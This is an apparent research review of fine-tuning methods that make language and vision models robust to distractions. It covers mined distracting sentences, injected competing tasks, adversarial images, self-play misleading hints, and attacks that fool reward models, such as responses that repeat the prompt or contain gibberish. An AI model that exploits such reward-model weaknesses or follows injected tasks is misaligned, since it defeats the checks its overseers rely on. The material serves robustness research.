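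The loss differs from ordinary DPO, and from Debiasing-DPO, because it pairs each response with its own image. It raises the probability of the preferred description given the original image and lowers that of the rejected description given the altered one. Because the inputs differ, the term $Z(x)$ no longer cancels, so the usual derivation of DPO doesn't justify this loss. The loss also doesn't train the model to describe an altered image correctly. Liu and colleagues found that it preserved performance on original images but added little robustness, so they added an SFT term that trains the model to give the original description given the altered image.

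They trained only the image encoder, attached to a small language model with 450 million parameters, and then moved the encoder into larger models. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model, the original encoder had a caption score of 115.5 on ordinary images and 4.0 under attack. The AdPO encoder trained on the smaller pixel changes scored 114.3 and 62.7. The earlier method that did best under the same attack, also trained on the smaller changes, scored 108.5 and 55.6. AdPO had no advantage on a test of questions about images, where its encoder scored 34.1 under attack and two earlier methods scored 34.9 and 35.1.

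Much of the robustness seems to come from the SFT term, although the paper is inconsistent about the effect of the term's weight. One passage says that a higher weight improves robustness but worsens performance on ordinary images, as the formula suggests, while another says the reverse.

### Whose mistakes to use

The recipes differ mainly in who writes the responses and how much the trainer has to know about the right answer.

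| Recipe | Preferred response | Rejected response | How it identifies good responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | correct answer from earlier experiments | wrong answer from earlier experiments | answer key |
| *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* | undistracted answer from a panel | distracted or wrong answer from a panel | judge model and annotators |
| Nam and Demszky | model's own reasoning without the context | its own reasoning with the context | assumes that undistracted reasoning is better |
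| Liu and colleagues | model's description of the original image | its description of the altered image | assumes that the original description is right |

Using the target model's own mistakes as rejected responses focuses training on errors the model really makes. If the rejected response is a mistake that the model would almost never make, DPO can lower its log-probability by another 10 nats and reach a loss of 0.313 without changing what the model does. *Gradient-Gated DPO* observed this kind of suppression in a small model, where responses that were already unlikely lost a disproportionate amount of probability, while probability concentrated on outputs in which the model was already confident. For a distracted model, the confident output may be the mistake that training should remove.

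*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives theoretical support for the same choice. In its analysis, a training step raises a response's probability only if that response wins comparisons more often than the current model implies, and a response that never appears in the data gets no preference signal. The data should therefore include the mistake the model makes most often.

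Finding a right answer from the same model is harder, because the tree search keeps only inputs that the model got wrong five times out of five. More sampling often helps, since if the true success rate on such an input is 14%, twenty new attempts will include at least one right answer about 95% of the time. But with four options, some right answers will be lucky guesses after confused reasoning, so a correct final letter is not enough to make a good preferred response. The model's answer to the clean question is a useful alternative if it is correct and the distraction is irrelevant.

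### How many pairs to take from one question

Judging by Huang and colleagues' cost experiment, a successful search yields about three versions of the same question on average. Pairing each version with several wrong answers would multiply the number of pairs further. The resulting data set looks large but contains few different questions, and the questions on which the search most easily made the model fail have the most influence. Limiting each question to one or two pairs, with distractions that favor different wrong options, would make the data set more even.

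The repetition also complicates testing. If someone randomly assigns 80% of the pairs to training and a test question has two other versions in the data, there is a 96% chance that at least one is in the training set. The model could then do well by remembering the answer. Keeping all versions of a question in the same set avoids this.

### Whether to include clean inputs

When every training prompt contains a distraction, as in the panel's data, the model gets no practice in recognizing when there is nothing to ignore. Debiasing-DPO includes clean inputs through its SFT term, and AdPO includes them through the original images. Neither paper compares training with and without clean inputs, so the evidence that they matter is indirect. Some of it comes from the experiments on retrieved passages, where an 8B model trained only on hard passages became slightly worse on ordinary ones.

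Even with clean questions included, a model could lower its loss by learning to reject whatever answer the added text favors, because the tree search aims every added sentence at a wrong option. The model would then do worse when a user supplied a helpful fact. Nam and Demszky's design is less open to this shortcut because some of their sentences push the rating up and others are meant to push it down. For multiple-choice questions, the equivalent would be to mix in some additions that support the right answer and others, like the lunch break, that change it. In both cases the preferred response would use the added text, so the model would have to judge whether the text is relevant.

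## What fine-tuning on distractions has achieved

Researchers disagree about which kind of training works best against distractions. Huang and colleagues got large gains from DPO. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* reports almost no gain from DPO alone but a large gain from SFT. Lee and colleagues found that SFT usually made models worse, and had more success with reinforcement learning. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a model that reads images. They combined SFT with a penalty for changing its answer when irrelevant images appear.

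Only Huang and colleagues mined their distractions by searching for failures. The other three groups sampled theirs from existing collections or had a language model write them, without feedback from the model they were going to train. The injection study's filter was a mild form of mining because it dropped prompts that the whole panel handled well, but it used the panel's failures rather than those of the models trained later.

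### DPO on mined distractions

Before trying fine-tuning, Huang and colleagues prompted seven models to identify the key parts of each question and concentrate on them. GPT-4o-mini gained the most, rising from 18.5% to 21.1% on mined questions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost about one point. The average change was half a point.

For DPO, they set aside 20% of their roughly 1,200 preference pairs for testing and 10% of the rest for validation, leaving about 860 for training. They kept all versions of a question on the same side of the split. They trained for five epochs.

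| Model | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 25.7% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 44.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 19.5% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.2% | not trained |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.9% | not trained |
| GPT-4o | 56.8% | not trained |

All nine accuracies are consistent with a test set of 241 items, which would give each a standard error of about three points. The error would be somewhat larger if several items are versions of the same question, but the gains would still be too large to be due to chance.

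Phi-3.5-mini finished ahead of GPT-4o, although GPT-4o had not been fine-tuned on this kind of question. The test set also seems easier than the full collection of mined questions. GPT-4o scored 56.8% on it and Qwen2.5-72B scored 51.9%, each higher than the same model's score on the mined questions from any of the four benchmarks, so a different mixture of benchmarks can't be the reason. A likelier reason is that every pair needs a correct answer from some model, which excludes questions that all the models failed. This rule probably removed some broken items, along with some of the most effective valid distractions.

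Huang and colleagues conclude that training can fix the weakness but prompting cannot. The gap between half a point from prompting and 17 to 49 points from DPO makes this believable, but they tested prompting on seven models and DPO on three other, smaller models. The smaller models might have responded differently to the prompt instruction.

### Ability or knowledge

Huang and colleagues also argue that DPO taught the models to ignore irrelevant text and did not teach them new facts. Their evidence is that most of the originally incorrect answers stayed incorrect after training. The fraction that did, reported in a column called "Retain", was 78.8% for Gemma-2-2B, 76.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and 82.1% for Phi-3.5-mini.

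This column can't be about the distracted questions. Phi-3.5-mini got 80.5% of those wrong before training. If 82.1% of these errors had remained, it would have got at least 66% of the questions wrong, so its accuracy would have been at most 34%, but it was 68%. The figures for the other two models lead to a similar contradiction.

The column makes sense if it describes the questions without distractions. DPO would then have corrected about 18% of Phi-3.5-mini's mistakes on them. If the model originally answered 65% of these test questions correctly, correcting 18% of the rest would add about six points, whereas its accuracy on distracted questions rose by 48.5 points. Most of that gain would then have come from questions it could already answer without distractions, as Huang and colleagues claim.

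The 65% is a guess, because the paper gives no clean accuracy for the three trained models, but it can't be much too high. If Phi-3.5-mini's clean accuracy had been below about 61%, correcting 18% of its mistakes would not have raised its accuracy to 68%, unless the added text sometimes helped.

Even on this reading, "Retain" counts only the mistakes that survived training, not the correct answers that training turned into mistakes. If DPO had made a tenth of Phi-3.5-mini's correct clean answers wrong, that would have cancelled the six-point gain from its corrected mistakes without changing the "Retain" column.

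Even if the models learned no new facts, they did not necessarily get better at ignoring irrelevant text. The test questions were different from the training questions, so the models had little chance to learn the relevant facts from the training pairs. But they could have learned a shortcut, such as avoiding whichever option the added sentences favor, or learned what correct answers tend to look like. In the examples about rain and coffee, the correct option is the one that rejects the question's premise. A model that learned to prefer such options would improve on both without reading the added sentences any more carefully.

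Training another copy of each model on the same questions without the added sentences would help separate these explanations. If that copy also did much better on questions with distractions, less of the improvement could be attributed to training on the distractions.

### SFT on competing tasks

*Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* uses more intrusive distractions than Huang and colleagues' sentences. Each is a complete task, such as a mathematics problem or a logic puzzle, with an instruction that conflicts with the user's request. A model therefore has to stay on the user's task as well as avoid a misleading hint.

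Besides their 1,500 preference pairs for DPO, the researchers prepared 5,100 examples for SFT from the same panel's responses. To choose the SFT examples, they had a judge model estimate what share of each response's sentences added a correct step and what share clearly related to the question. They kept the responses with the highest averages, so the SFT data favored reasoning that stayed on the subject.

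They trained four open reasoning models in three ways and tested them under attack on five benchmarks. The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a re-annotated part of MMLU. The scores for the untrained models under attack were derived from the changes that the paper lists.

| Model | No attack, untrained | Attack, untrained | After DPO | After SFT | After SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 63.2% | 30.2% | 30.0% | 38.5% | 39.0% |
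| Qwen3-4B | 80.3% | 13.7% | 14.4% | 60.7% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 55.8% | 57.8% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 74.9% | 7.2% | 7.6% | 54.5% | 55.1% |

In the paper's own results, DPO alone lowered accuracy in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and by half a point on average, though the paper describes its effect as a modest gain. SFT raised accuracy by 22 points on average.

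Adding DPO after SFT raised scores by about one more point on average, excluding one result that looks wrong. On a test of following instructions, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 18.5% after SFT to 56.6% after DPO, while none of the other 19 scores changed by more than five points at that stage.

Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 4.5% to 57.8%, recovering about two thirds of what it had lost to the attack but remaining 26 points below its original accuracy without an attack. The benefit also varied a lot between models. Across the five benchmarks, SFT alone raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by an average of 35 points and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's by less than three.

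DPO had less than a third as many examples as SFT, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss. But if the amount of data fully explained the difference, one would expect 1,500 pairs to achieve at least part of the gain.

### Rewards for answers and for finding the right evidence

Lee and colleagues built their training set, NoisyInstruct, from questions in many subjects, including mathematics, programming and science. Some examples contain only the question. Others add a distraction, a hint, or both. A hint is a passage of useful background that doesn't give away the answer. The distractions are random documents, unrelated chat histories, or "hard" passages that a language model wrote to seem related to the question without helping to answer it.

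They compared four remedies:

- **Prompting:** the untrained model received a prompt designed to help it find and use relevant passages in a long input.
- **SFT:** the model learned to write out the helpful reference passage along with the answer.
- **Outcome rewards:** in reinforcement learning, the model earned a reward when a judge model accepted its final answer.
- **Outcome and rationale rewards:** the model earned a further reward for copying or paraphrasing the helpful information into a marked part of its response, where a judge compared it with the reference.

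Both kinds of reinforcement learning used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The next table shows scores with hard distractions on NoisyBench, the paper's collection of eleven benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Prompting | SFT | Outcome rewards | Outcome and rationale rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
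| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

These scores are again harmonic means. The untrained DeepSeek model's overall score is low mostly because it scored 0.8 on a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop. Its ordinary average rises from 26.8 to 42.4 after training with both rewards, an increase of 58%, compared with the 306% reported in the paper.

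The rationale reward added about two points for each model. With unrelated chat histories, outcome rewards alone lowered the DeepSeek model's score from 23.0 to 21.6, while the two rewards together raised it to 26.5. Lee and colleagues explain that a correct final answer earns the same outcome reward whether the model used the right evidence, remembered the answer or guessed it. The share of responses with distracted reasoning fell steadily during training with the rationale reward.

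GRPO may provide another reason. Lee and colleagues sampled three attempts per prompt, and if all three earn the same reward, none is above average and the model learns nothing from them. When only the final answer counts, this happens in about 64% of groups for an input that the model gets right 14% of the time. A second reward for finding the useful passage can still separate two attempts with wrong answers if only one of them found it. This matters for mined distractions because the search collects inputs with very low success rates. However, a rationale reward needs useful evidence in the input, and Huang and colleagues' questions contain nothing helpful to copy.

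The gains were smallest for the largest model. Qwen3-30B-A3B improved by 0.7 points with outcome rewards and 2.8 with both, compared with 6.9 and 8.8 for Qwen3-4B.

The smaller model's starting score of 24.6 is puzzling. According to the appendix, the model used for training was Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. In the paper's main benchmark results, that model scored 32.7 on the same hard distractions without any training, almost as high as the 33.4 that the trained Qwen3-4B reached. The 24.6 probably comes from a different version of the model or different settings. The comparison between training methods can still be valid, but switching to a better version of the untrained model might have brought a similar improvement.

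The scoring is also generous. For benchmarks without their own rule on repeated attempts, Lee and colleagues used eight attempts and estimated the chance that at least one was correct. A model with a 14% chance of success on each attempt would score about 70%. Someone who asks a question only once would notice distraction much more often than these scores suggest.

Training with both rewards also improved scores on the eleven benchmarks without distractions. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the training data included clean examples. They generated the hard distractions for training and testing in the same way, so the gains on inputs with distractions may not carry over to other kinds of distractions.

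### Keeping the answer the same

Huynh and colleagues studied how models answer questions about a single image when the prompt also contains irrelevant images. They adapted five benchmarks, with 9,052 questions in total, and added up to five randomly chosen images to each question. For most benchmarks, they checked the candidate images and rejected any that could support an answer by itself. They measured "circular accuracy", which counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly under every rotation of the options.

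Adding five irrelevant images lowered the circular accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, from 70.7% to 51.4%. Telling the model which image was relevant lowered circular accuracy further, to 45.6%, although average accuracy over single answers rose slightly. The model could usually identify the relevant image, so something other than selection was causing the errors. Its accuracy recovered fully when Huynh and colleagues removed the other images after it chose correctly.

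They traced much of the problem to the model's middle layers, where information from the irrelevant images flows into the words of the question. Blocking this flow corrected 47% of the failures but made 5% of the previously correct answers wrong. Because blocking requires someone to label the irrelevant images in advance, they looked for a way to train the model to ignore those images.

They used the loss

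$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\lambda}{4}\sum_{N\in\{1,2,4,8\}} \mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_N), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_N) = \sum_a p_0(a)\log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_N(a)}$$

The first term trains the model to give the correct option. $p_0(a)$ is the probability the model assigns to option $a$ with only the relevant image, and $p_N(a)$ is the probability with $N$ irrelevant images added. The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. If the model gives four options 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% with only the relevant image, and 30%, 50%, 10% and 10% after irrelevant images are added, the divergence is 0.43.

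The penalty treats $p_0$ as fixed, so it pulls the distracted output toward the clean one and never the reverse. It resembles Nam and Demszky's method, which trains the model to prefer its own undistracted response, but it compares probabilities over the answer options and needs no written responses. The comparison is simple when a model answers with one letter and much harder when it reasons first.

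Huynh and colleagues trained on 12,708 questions from other data sets, each with zero, one, two, four and eight irrelevant images. They also trained a control on the same data without the penalty. These are the averages over the five benchmarks:

| Training | No irrelevant images | Five irrelevant images | Loss from distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 51.4% | 19.3 points |
| SFT | 72.0% | 64.1% | 7.9 points |
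| SFT with penalty ($\lambda = 1$) | 74.8% | 67.0% | 7.8 points |

SFT on distracted examples accounted for nearly all of the reduction in the loss from distraction. The penalty added about three points with five irrelevant images and almost exactly as much with none. It therefore seems to have made the model better at the questions in general, without further reducing its sensitivity to irrelevant images. The attention measurements fit this interpretation, because attention moved from the irrelevant images to the relevant one in both trained models.

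The penalty may have limited the damage that SFT can do. On a counting benchmark, SFT alone lowered accuracy on single images from 68.0% to 61.2%, while SFT with the penalty left it at 67.9%. One possible reason is that the penalty trains the model toward the clean output, which usually gives some probability to several options, whereas the answer key puts it all on one. This may discourage the model from overfitting to the training questions. The penalty prevented only part of the loss on What'sUp, a benchmark about where objects are in relation to each other. Accuracy on single images there fell from 92.2% to 85.9% with SFT alone and to 88.4% with the penalty.

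The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, also matters. Huynh and colleagues tried four values, and with five irrelevant images the results ranged from 0.3 points below SFT alone to 2.9 points above it. Part of the 2.9-point gain may be due to chance, since it is the best of four results.

### Why DPO and SFT change places

The next table compares the four studies. Each cell shows the percentage-point change in score, relative to the untrained model, on distracted inputs. The figures for Lee and colleagues are for hard distractions, and those for Huynh and colleagues are for five irrelevant images.

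| Study | Distractions | Prompting | DPO | SFT | Other training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | mined | −1 to +3 | +17 to +49 | not tested | not tested |
| *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* | sampled tasks | not tested | −0.5 on average | +22 on average | SFT then DPO: about 1 more than SFT |
| Lee and colleagues | written on request | +0.4 to +8 | not tested | −14 to +8 | both rewards: +3 to +19 |
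| Huynh and colleagues | random images | −6 | not tested | +13 | SFT with penalty: +16 |

Very few of these differences come from direct comparisons. Only the injection study compared DPO with SFT on the same models, and SFT did better on competing tasks. Only Lee and colleagues compared SFT with reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning did better on NoisyBench. None of the four studies compared DPO with reinforcement learning. The evidence does not support a broader ranking of the methods. Explanations for the differences between studies are conjecture, although some fit the results better than others.

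DPO may have failed in the injection study partly because the pairs contained other models' responses, which the trained models would rarely have written themselves. Something else must have contributed, though, because DPO worked for Huang and colleagues, whose pairs probably came from other models too.

Response length is a better candidate. DPO adds up changes in log-probability over a whole response, so with long responses, a tiny change to each token's probability can produce a given margin. The panel in the injection study had to write at least 500 tokens per response. With $\beta = 0.1$ and two responses of that length, shifting each token's probability by about 1% in the right direction is enough to reduce the loss from 0.693 to 0.313. The model might still start on the wrong task as often as before. SFT doesn't allow this, because its loss stays high until the model assigns high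 probability to the tokens of the good response. Huang and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens, and theirs were probably much shorter on average, but this is only a difference of degree.

The two tasks also require different changes in the model. On a mined multiple-choice question, the model already considers the right option, and DPO only has to make the model prefer it. Under the injected tasks, the untrained Qwen3-8B was rarely right on MMLU-Redux (4.5%) or on JudgeLM, a test of comparing two responses (about 6%). In such cases SFT can demonstrate the missing behaviour directly, which would also explain why DPO added a small gain after SFT. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because DPO alone also brought no real gain on the other three benchmarks, where the untrained model scored between 28% and 37%.

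SFT's mixed record is harder to explain. Lee and colleagues attribute it to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities while learning something new. Their results for Qwen3-30B-A3B fit this explanation well. After SFT, its scores with hard distractions fell on all eleven benchmarks, including from 55.3 to 30.6 on competition mathematics. This looks more like a general loss of ability than a new vulnerability to distractions.

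The effect of SFT depends on more than the model. Models named Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B appear in both studies, but a different one benefits more from SFT in each. In the injection study, SFT raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by an average of 28 points over the five benchmarks and the DeepSeek model's by less than three. In Lee and colleagues' results for hard distractions, SFT lowered Qwen3-4B's score by eight points and raised the DeepSeek model's by eight. The training data or the tests must therefore matter a great deal.

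The benefit of fine-tuning probably also depends on how much accuracy the distractions removed. The injected tasks reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Redux from 84% to under 5%, so SFT could have lowered its general ability by ten or twenty points and still produced a large gain under attack. When distractions do less harm, the same loss of ability can outweigh the benefit. Measuring clean accuracy after each kind of training would test this explanation.

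"DPO" and "SFT" can also refer to very different amounts of training. In *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, Shbita, Hind and colleagues (2026) used SFT, then five stages of reinforcement learning, then DPO. Their models read prompts in a special notation that marks which parts are instructions and which are data. The SFT data included 133,000 examples with irrelevant instructions or passages. The final DPO stage used only about 1,000 pairs, drawn from the models' own responses. One pass through them in batches of 32 gave about 31 updates, at a learning rate 400 times lower than Huang and colleagues'. Learning rates are not directly comparable if one group trained the whole model and the other trained a small set of added parameters, as Huang and colleagues probably did. Even so, DPO was the entire treatment in Huang and colleagues' study and only a light final step in this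 one.

Shbita and colleagues put DPO last so that the reinforcement learning stages, which didn't cover injected instructions, could not undo its effect. In a test where injected instructions arrived through an agent's tools, their 3-billion-parameter model followed 5.6% of them, compared with 99.2% for a conventionally trained version. These results are for the finished model only, so we can't tell from them how much each stage contributed or whether a different order would have worked as well.

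The four main studies also don't show whether mining produces better training data than sampling. Huang and colleagues had the largest gain from DPO, but they did not train a model on unmined distractions for comparison. Amiraz and colleagues compared mined passages with ordinary retrieved ones and found that mining worked better, but their mined set also contained more examples with no relevant passage. A fairer test would add distractions from a single generator to one set of questions. One copy of the model would train on the distractions that made the model fail, and another on the same number chosen at random.

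## Searching again as the model learns

Huang and colleagues searched for distractions once, before training. A set mined this way reflects the model's weaknesses at that time, so it becomes outdated as the model trains. Suppose the model's success rate on a mined question rises from 14% to 90%. In reinforcement learning with eight attempts per question, all eight will now be right 43% of the time, and the model learns nothing from those attempts. DPO has a similar problem, because each pair changes the model less as the pair's margin grows. The set also contains no examples of weaknesses that appeared during training.

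In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested whether updating the target model helps when people write the inputs. Crowd workers read a paragraph and wrote statements that did or did not follow from it. One group tried to fool the same model for 20 rounds. A second group tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round on everything the group had written so far. A third group wrote without a model. Other workers checked all the labels. The researchers then trained a model on each collection and tested it on about 980 statements that experts had written without trying to fool any model.

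For the first four rounds, training on the statements written without a model gave the best results. By round 20, training on those written against the updated model worked best. It led to 26% fewer errors than training on the statements written without a model, and its lead over training on those written against the fixed model was statistically significant. The updated-model collection was also the smallest after label checking, with 6,911 statements compared with 7,102 and 7,684 in the other two.

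### One model in two roles

*Seirênes* (May 2026) automates this process and updates the search throughout training. A single language model both writes the distractions and solves the problems, with different prompts for the two roles. For each mathematics problem, it goes through three stages:

1. The model answers the problem eight times, which gives its clean success rate.
2. The model writes two short hints that look useful but lead toward a wrong approach. The prompt suggests common mistakes to encourage, such as trusting symmetry too much or treating a special case as typical.
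3. The model answers the problem eight more times with each hint. A checker compares these answers with the original answer key.

The hints are closer to bad advice than to irrelevant text. The solver's prompt introduces each one as a hint that "might help you solve the question, or not". Presenting the hints as advice gives some protection against changing the right answer, since bad advice about a method leaves the problem unchanged. However, no separate step checks each hint, so one that added a new condition to the problem could receive a high reward.

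One example asks for the smallest value of $x^2+16y^2$ when $3x+4y=10$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard tool for such problems, gives

$$100 = (3\cdot x + 1\cdot 4y)^2 \le (3^2+1^2)(x^2+16y^2)$$

The minimum is therefore 10, at $x=3$ and $y=1/4$. The hint is to use the same inequality with $3^2+4^2$ in place of $3^2+1^2$. That version is also true, but it only shows that the value is at least 4, and no choice of $x$ and $y$ gives 4. Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered 10 without the hint and 4 with it. At the point suggested in the hint, the expression equals $(50/13)^2$, or about 14.8, but Gemini wrote that it equals 4.

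### The reward for a misleading hint

The reward for a hint is the model's success rate without the hint minus its success rate with it. If a hint lowers success from 0.8 to 0.2, the reward is 0.6. If it lowers success from 0.2 to 0, the reward is only 0.2, even though the model now fails every time. If a hint helps the model, raising success from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is −0.3.

A simpler reward, one minus the success rate with the hint, would reverse the order of the first two cases. The first hint would earn 0.8 and the second 1.0, so the hint writer would get the most reward for problems the model could barely solve even without the hint.

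Noise in these success rates matters less here than in a search that keeps only the most harmful candidates. A hint with no effect will sometimes appear harmful and sometimes helpful, but the two results enter training with opposite signs, so the errors tend to cancel.

### Three separate updates

All three stages produce training data for the same parameters, but each has its own update.

The clean answers are used to train the model on ordinary problems with GRPO, which makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely. This clean training continues throughout because the finished model has to work without hints, and a model that saw only misleading hints might learn to treat everything in its prompt as unreliable. Clean training also helps sustain the search, since the reward for a hint can never exceed the clean success rate. The paper's ablations don't include a run without clean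 training, so its contribution is unknown.

Training on the hints teaches the model to mislead. The update multiplies each hint's gradient by that hint's reward, whereas GRPO would compare the hint with others for the same problem. With only two hints per problem, GRPO would lose useful information because it rescales rewards within a group. It would make the first hint more likely and the second less likely by the same amount, whether they earned 0.6 and 0.5 or 0.6 and −0.1.

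Training on the answers given with hints teaches the model to solve problems despite the hints. GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same problem with the same hint. If it pooled the answers for both hints, those given with the weaker hint would tend to look better just because the problem is easier to solve with that hint.

Each update starts only after the program has collected enough data, such as 1,024 clean answers or 256 hints. The program drops groups in which every answer earned the same reward and discards data more than three updates old.

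### Accuracy on ordinary problems

The main tests contain no hints. They measure average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, including recent competitions:

| Model | Untrained | Standard reinforcement learning (DAPO) | Best method with helpful text | *Seirênes* | Gain over untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8% | 17.4% | 18.7% | 22.9% | 9.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.8% | 52.1% | 53.3% | 58.0% | 10.2 points |
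| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 56.7% | 60.1% | not tested | 63.9% | 7.2 points |

The researchers trained DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, with the same budget. Another variant, Dr.GRPO, reached 53.7% with Qwen3-4B. Standard reinforcement learning therefore accounts for about 40% to 60% of the gains, and misleading hints added roughly 4 to 5.5 points to the best standard result for each model. The methods with helpful text train on hints or on solutions from stronger models. Their scores come from models that other groups already released, so differences in training data and budget may explain part of the gap.

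To test whether the extra answers alone could explain the gain, the researchers ran three programs for 40 hours each on identical hardware. One sampled eight clean answers per problem, another sampled 24, and the third sampled eight clean answers and sixteen with hints. The program with hints learned fastest and finished highest, although this comparison used only one benchmark, the 2025 AIME competition. Increasing the number of hints from one to two and then to four also raised average accuracy, but required more sampling.

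Surprisingly, training with misleading hints improves accuracy on problems without hints. The model may have learned to check its reasoning more carefully, as the researchers suggest. A less interesting explanation is that hints make easy problems useful for training again. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time, it learns nothing from 43% of its groups of eight answers because all eight are right. If a hint lowers the rate to 60%, all eight are right in fewer than 2% of groups. The researchers could test this explanation by making the same problems harder in another way, such as with larger numbers or more steps.

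### Whether the hints have to change

Two further runs used hints written once, before training. Qwen3-4B wrote one set with the same prompt, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote the other. Both sets helped, but neither helped as much as hints that the model kept rewriting. The researchers conclude that fixed hints become less effective as the model learns to resist them.

Their evidence is the number of training steps on which hints lowered average success by more than five percentage points. Converted from the percentages in the paper, the counts are:

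| Hints | First 103 steps | Last 103 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Written once by Qwen3-4B | 9 | 4 |
| Written once by Gemini 3 Flash | 4 | 1 |
| Rewritten throughout training | 19 | 21 |

The fixed hints lost strength, together going from 13 strong steps to five, but these numbers are small. If the hints had kept their full effect, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance about 10% of the time.

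The larger difference is that, in the first half of training, the rewritten hints already had about twice as many strong steps as the model's fixed ones. Training had improved the hint writer, so the rewritten hints were stronger as well as newer. To separate these effects, one could save the hints from the end of a run and train a copy of the original model on them. If it did as well as a model trained with constantly changing hints, strength would matter more than freshness.

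A similar method provides some evidence on this question. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, trained models to recover from errors inserted into their own partial solutions. The attacker rewrites a short passage of a correct solution so that it contains a mistake, and the model has to continue from there. The researchers varied the attacker used in training and tested Qwen3-4B on grade-school arithmetic with errors written by GPT-5:

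| Attacker during training | Accuracy after an inserted error |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 8.9% |
| The model itself, without training as an attacker | 33.2% |
| GPT-5, without training as an attacker | 78.0% |
| The model itself, trained as an attacker | 81.2% |

Training the attacker made a large difference when the model attacked itself. But GPT-5 did nearly as well without adapting to the model, which suggests that a strong attacker may be enough. This comparison favors GPT-5, since it also wrote the test errors. In *Seirênes*, by contrast, hints from a stronger model had less effect than the small model's own. A strong model is evidently good at inserting errors into a solution, but may be worse at guessing what advice will mislead a particular weaker model.

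### Other distractions and other models

The researchers tested Qwen3-4B on altered benchmarks to find out whether the training helped with other kinds of text. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the distractions for these tests, using different prompts from those in training. The middle column gives the range for three methods that train with helpful hints.

| Test | Untrained | Helpful hints | *Seirênes* |
|---|---|---|---|
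| Mathematics problems with small changes, accuracy | 93.9 | 93.9 to 95.7 | 97.4 |
| Mathematics problems with harder changes, accuracy | 73.9 | 71.7 to 76.3 | 79.1 |
| Arithmetic with irrelevant sentences, loss of accuracy | 2.96 | 3.57 to 7.39 | 3.05 |
| MMLU with distractions, loss of accuracy | 9.39 | 7.54 to 9.12 | 4.91 |
| OpenbookQA with distractions, loss of accuracy | 19.03 | 17.92 to 19.62 | 16.21 |

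The first two tests change the problems and contain no distractions. Any model that had become better at mathematics would probably improve on them, so they are weak evidence about resisting misleading text. The other three are more informative. Training on mathematics hints nearly halved the loss on MMLU, which covers many other subjects, but reduced the loss on OpenbookQA by only 15%. The loss on arithmetic with irrelevant sentences was small to begin with and increased slightly after training.

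The comparison doesn't include a model trained with DAPO or Dr.GRPO. Standard reinforcement learning on mathematics might also have made the model less distractible, so it is unclear how much of the improvement on MMLU came from the hints.

The researchers also tested the 4B model's hints on two closed models from late 2025, using one hint per problem and not selecting for hints that worked. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks fell from 39.6% to 35.7% for GPT-5.1 and from 78.4% to 73.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini's largest drop was 12.9 points, on a set of olympiad-level problems. GPT-5.1 probably used little or no reasoning, since it scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME without hints, below the untrained Qwen3-4B's 61.5%.

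These drops show that the hints can mislead models that the hint writer was not trained against. But training the hint writer may not have been necessary. The researchers did not test hints from the untrained 4B model on the same problems, and ordinary bad advice might have caused a similar drop.

### Repeated rounds of offline search

A simpler alternative is to finish a search, train on the results, and search again. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) applied this to reward models, which score a language model's responses so that reinforcement learning can improve them. They searched for bad responses that received high scores.

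They trained a language model to write such responses. They rewarded it for text that the target reward model scored above the average ordinary response but a second reward model scored very low, which they took as a sign that the response really was bad. Each target had a different weakness. One leading reward model gave high scores to responses that simply repeated the prompt, another to long text with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation. Human judges agreed that 79% to 100% of the attacks on these models had succeeded.

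In each round, Bukharin and colleagues built about 1,000 preference pairs, with an ordinary response preferred and an attack rejected. They added these to their existing data and trained a new reward model from scratch. They stopped after two rounds, when their attack no longer worked.

At this stopping point, their attack could no longer fool the new reward model, but the model could still have had weaknesses that the attack didn't find. In one of their experiments, an older attack that rewrites responses in styles such as Shakespearean English never fooled a reward model that the trained attacker fooled almost every time. Anyone using only the older attack would have stopped before the first round and called the model robust. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method also misses bad responses that both reward models score highly.

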